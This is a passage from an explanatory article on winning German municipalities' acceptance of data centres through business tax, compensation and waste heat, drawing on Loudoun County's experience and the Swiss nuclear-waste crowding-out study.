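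Opposition did not fall. Residents complained about noise, diesel generators and new high-voltage lines, and in March 2025 the county's elected board abolished the rule that had allowed data centres automatically in certain zones. Each new project now needs a public hearing and a board vote.

This counts against the idea that tax revenue secures lasting acceptance, but it does not show that revenue had no effect. The county let companies build for well over a decade, and the tax receipts very likely played a part in that. What changed was the number of buildings and how close they had come to people's homes. A small German town considering its first data centre is more like Loudoun twenty years ago than Loudoun today. Frankfurt and its surroundings are a better match for the present county.

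Loudoun's revenue was also larger and steadier than a German host town could expect. If resistance grew there despite tax cuts that every homeowner could see, a smaller and later sum in a municipal budget is unlikely to prevent resistance in Germany.

Elsewhere in the United States, voters in many local ballots at the November 2026 midterm elections supported halting construction, according to Knauth. Jarzombek cited the strong resistance there and said Germany wanted to take a different path, with clear environmental standards and financial compensation for municipalities. Loudoun tried compensation on a large scale, so the German approach would have to differ mainly in its environmental standards.

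### Could a town look bought?

An offer of money can make people more suspicious. The classic evidence is a 1993 Swiss survey in which the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 people about a nuclear waste store planned in their area. At first, 50.8 percent said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that parliament would compensate every resident of the host community each year, support fell to 24.6 percent. Raising the offer persuaded only one more person. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty.

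The Swiss result applies only partly to German data centres. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, and people could see accepting it as a sacrifice for the country. Few Germans are likely to feel that way about an American-owned commercial data centre. If anything, they may find it odd for such a company not to pay. The Swiss offer was also cash for individuals, whereas business tax goes into a municipal budget that the council controls in public.

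A tax share also looks less improper than a private deal, because the host town is legally entitled to it once the data centre operates and no councillor negotiates the amount. Payments that a developer and a town agree on while a planning decision is pending can look more like bribes. For wind power, parliament wrote into the renewable energy act that payment agreements under it do not count as an improper advantage under the criminal law on bribery. Data centres have no such protection. The guaranteed payments that Baker Tilly recommended therefore need careful drafting, and a town that wants them would do well to publish the contract.

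How the town spends the money probably matters too. Jarzombek spoke of schools and sports facilities because residents can see them. Under the usual rules, business tax goes into the general budget, where it may only reduce a deficit that residents had not noticed. A council could promise in advance to spend it on particular projects, but it could not bind its successors, who may well be in office when the first payment arrives. The Brandenburg Greens suggest spending their proposed payment on using waste heat or protecting local water, which would link the money more closely to people's fears about data centres.

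### Heat for the town

Waste heat avoids some of the weaknesses of tax. A heating network can take heat as soon as the servers start running, whether or not the operator makes a profit. If the heat is cheap enough to lower their bills, households would notice that more readily than tax revenue in the municipal accounts. The amount of heat also varies with how busy the servers are, but in a large data centre it rarely drops to nothing.

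The federal government reported in March that many operators are willing to supply their heat free or at cost, but that tax is an obstacle because it is due even on heat they give away. The government wants to work with the European Commission on a way to exempt this heat. The towns' heat plans, which federal law now requires, should also make it easier to see where a data centre could supply a heating network.

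These steps help where there is a network to supply. Jarzombek said in Potsdam that waste heat works well in cities such as Munich but is often barely practical in the countryside, for example in Brandenburg. He expected parliament to discuss the planned exemptions the following week. Without usable waste heat, the business tax would be the main incentive for rural towns to accept a data centre.
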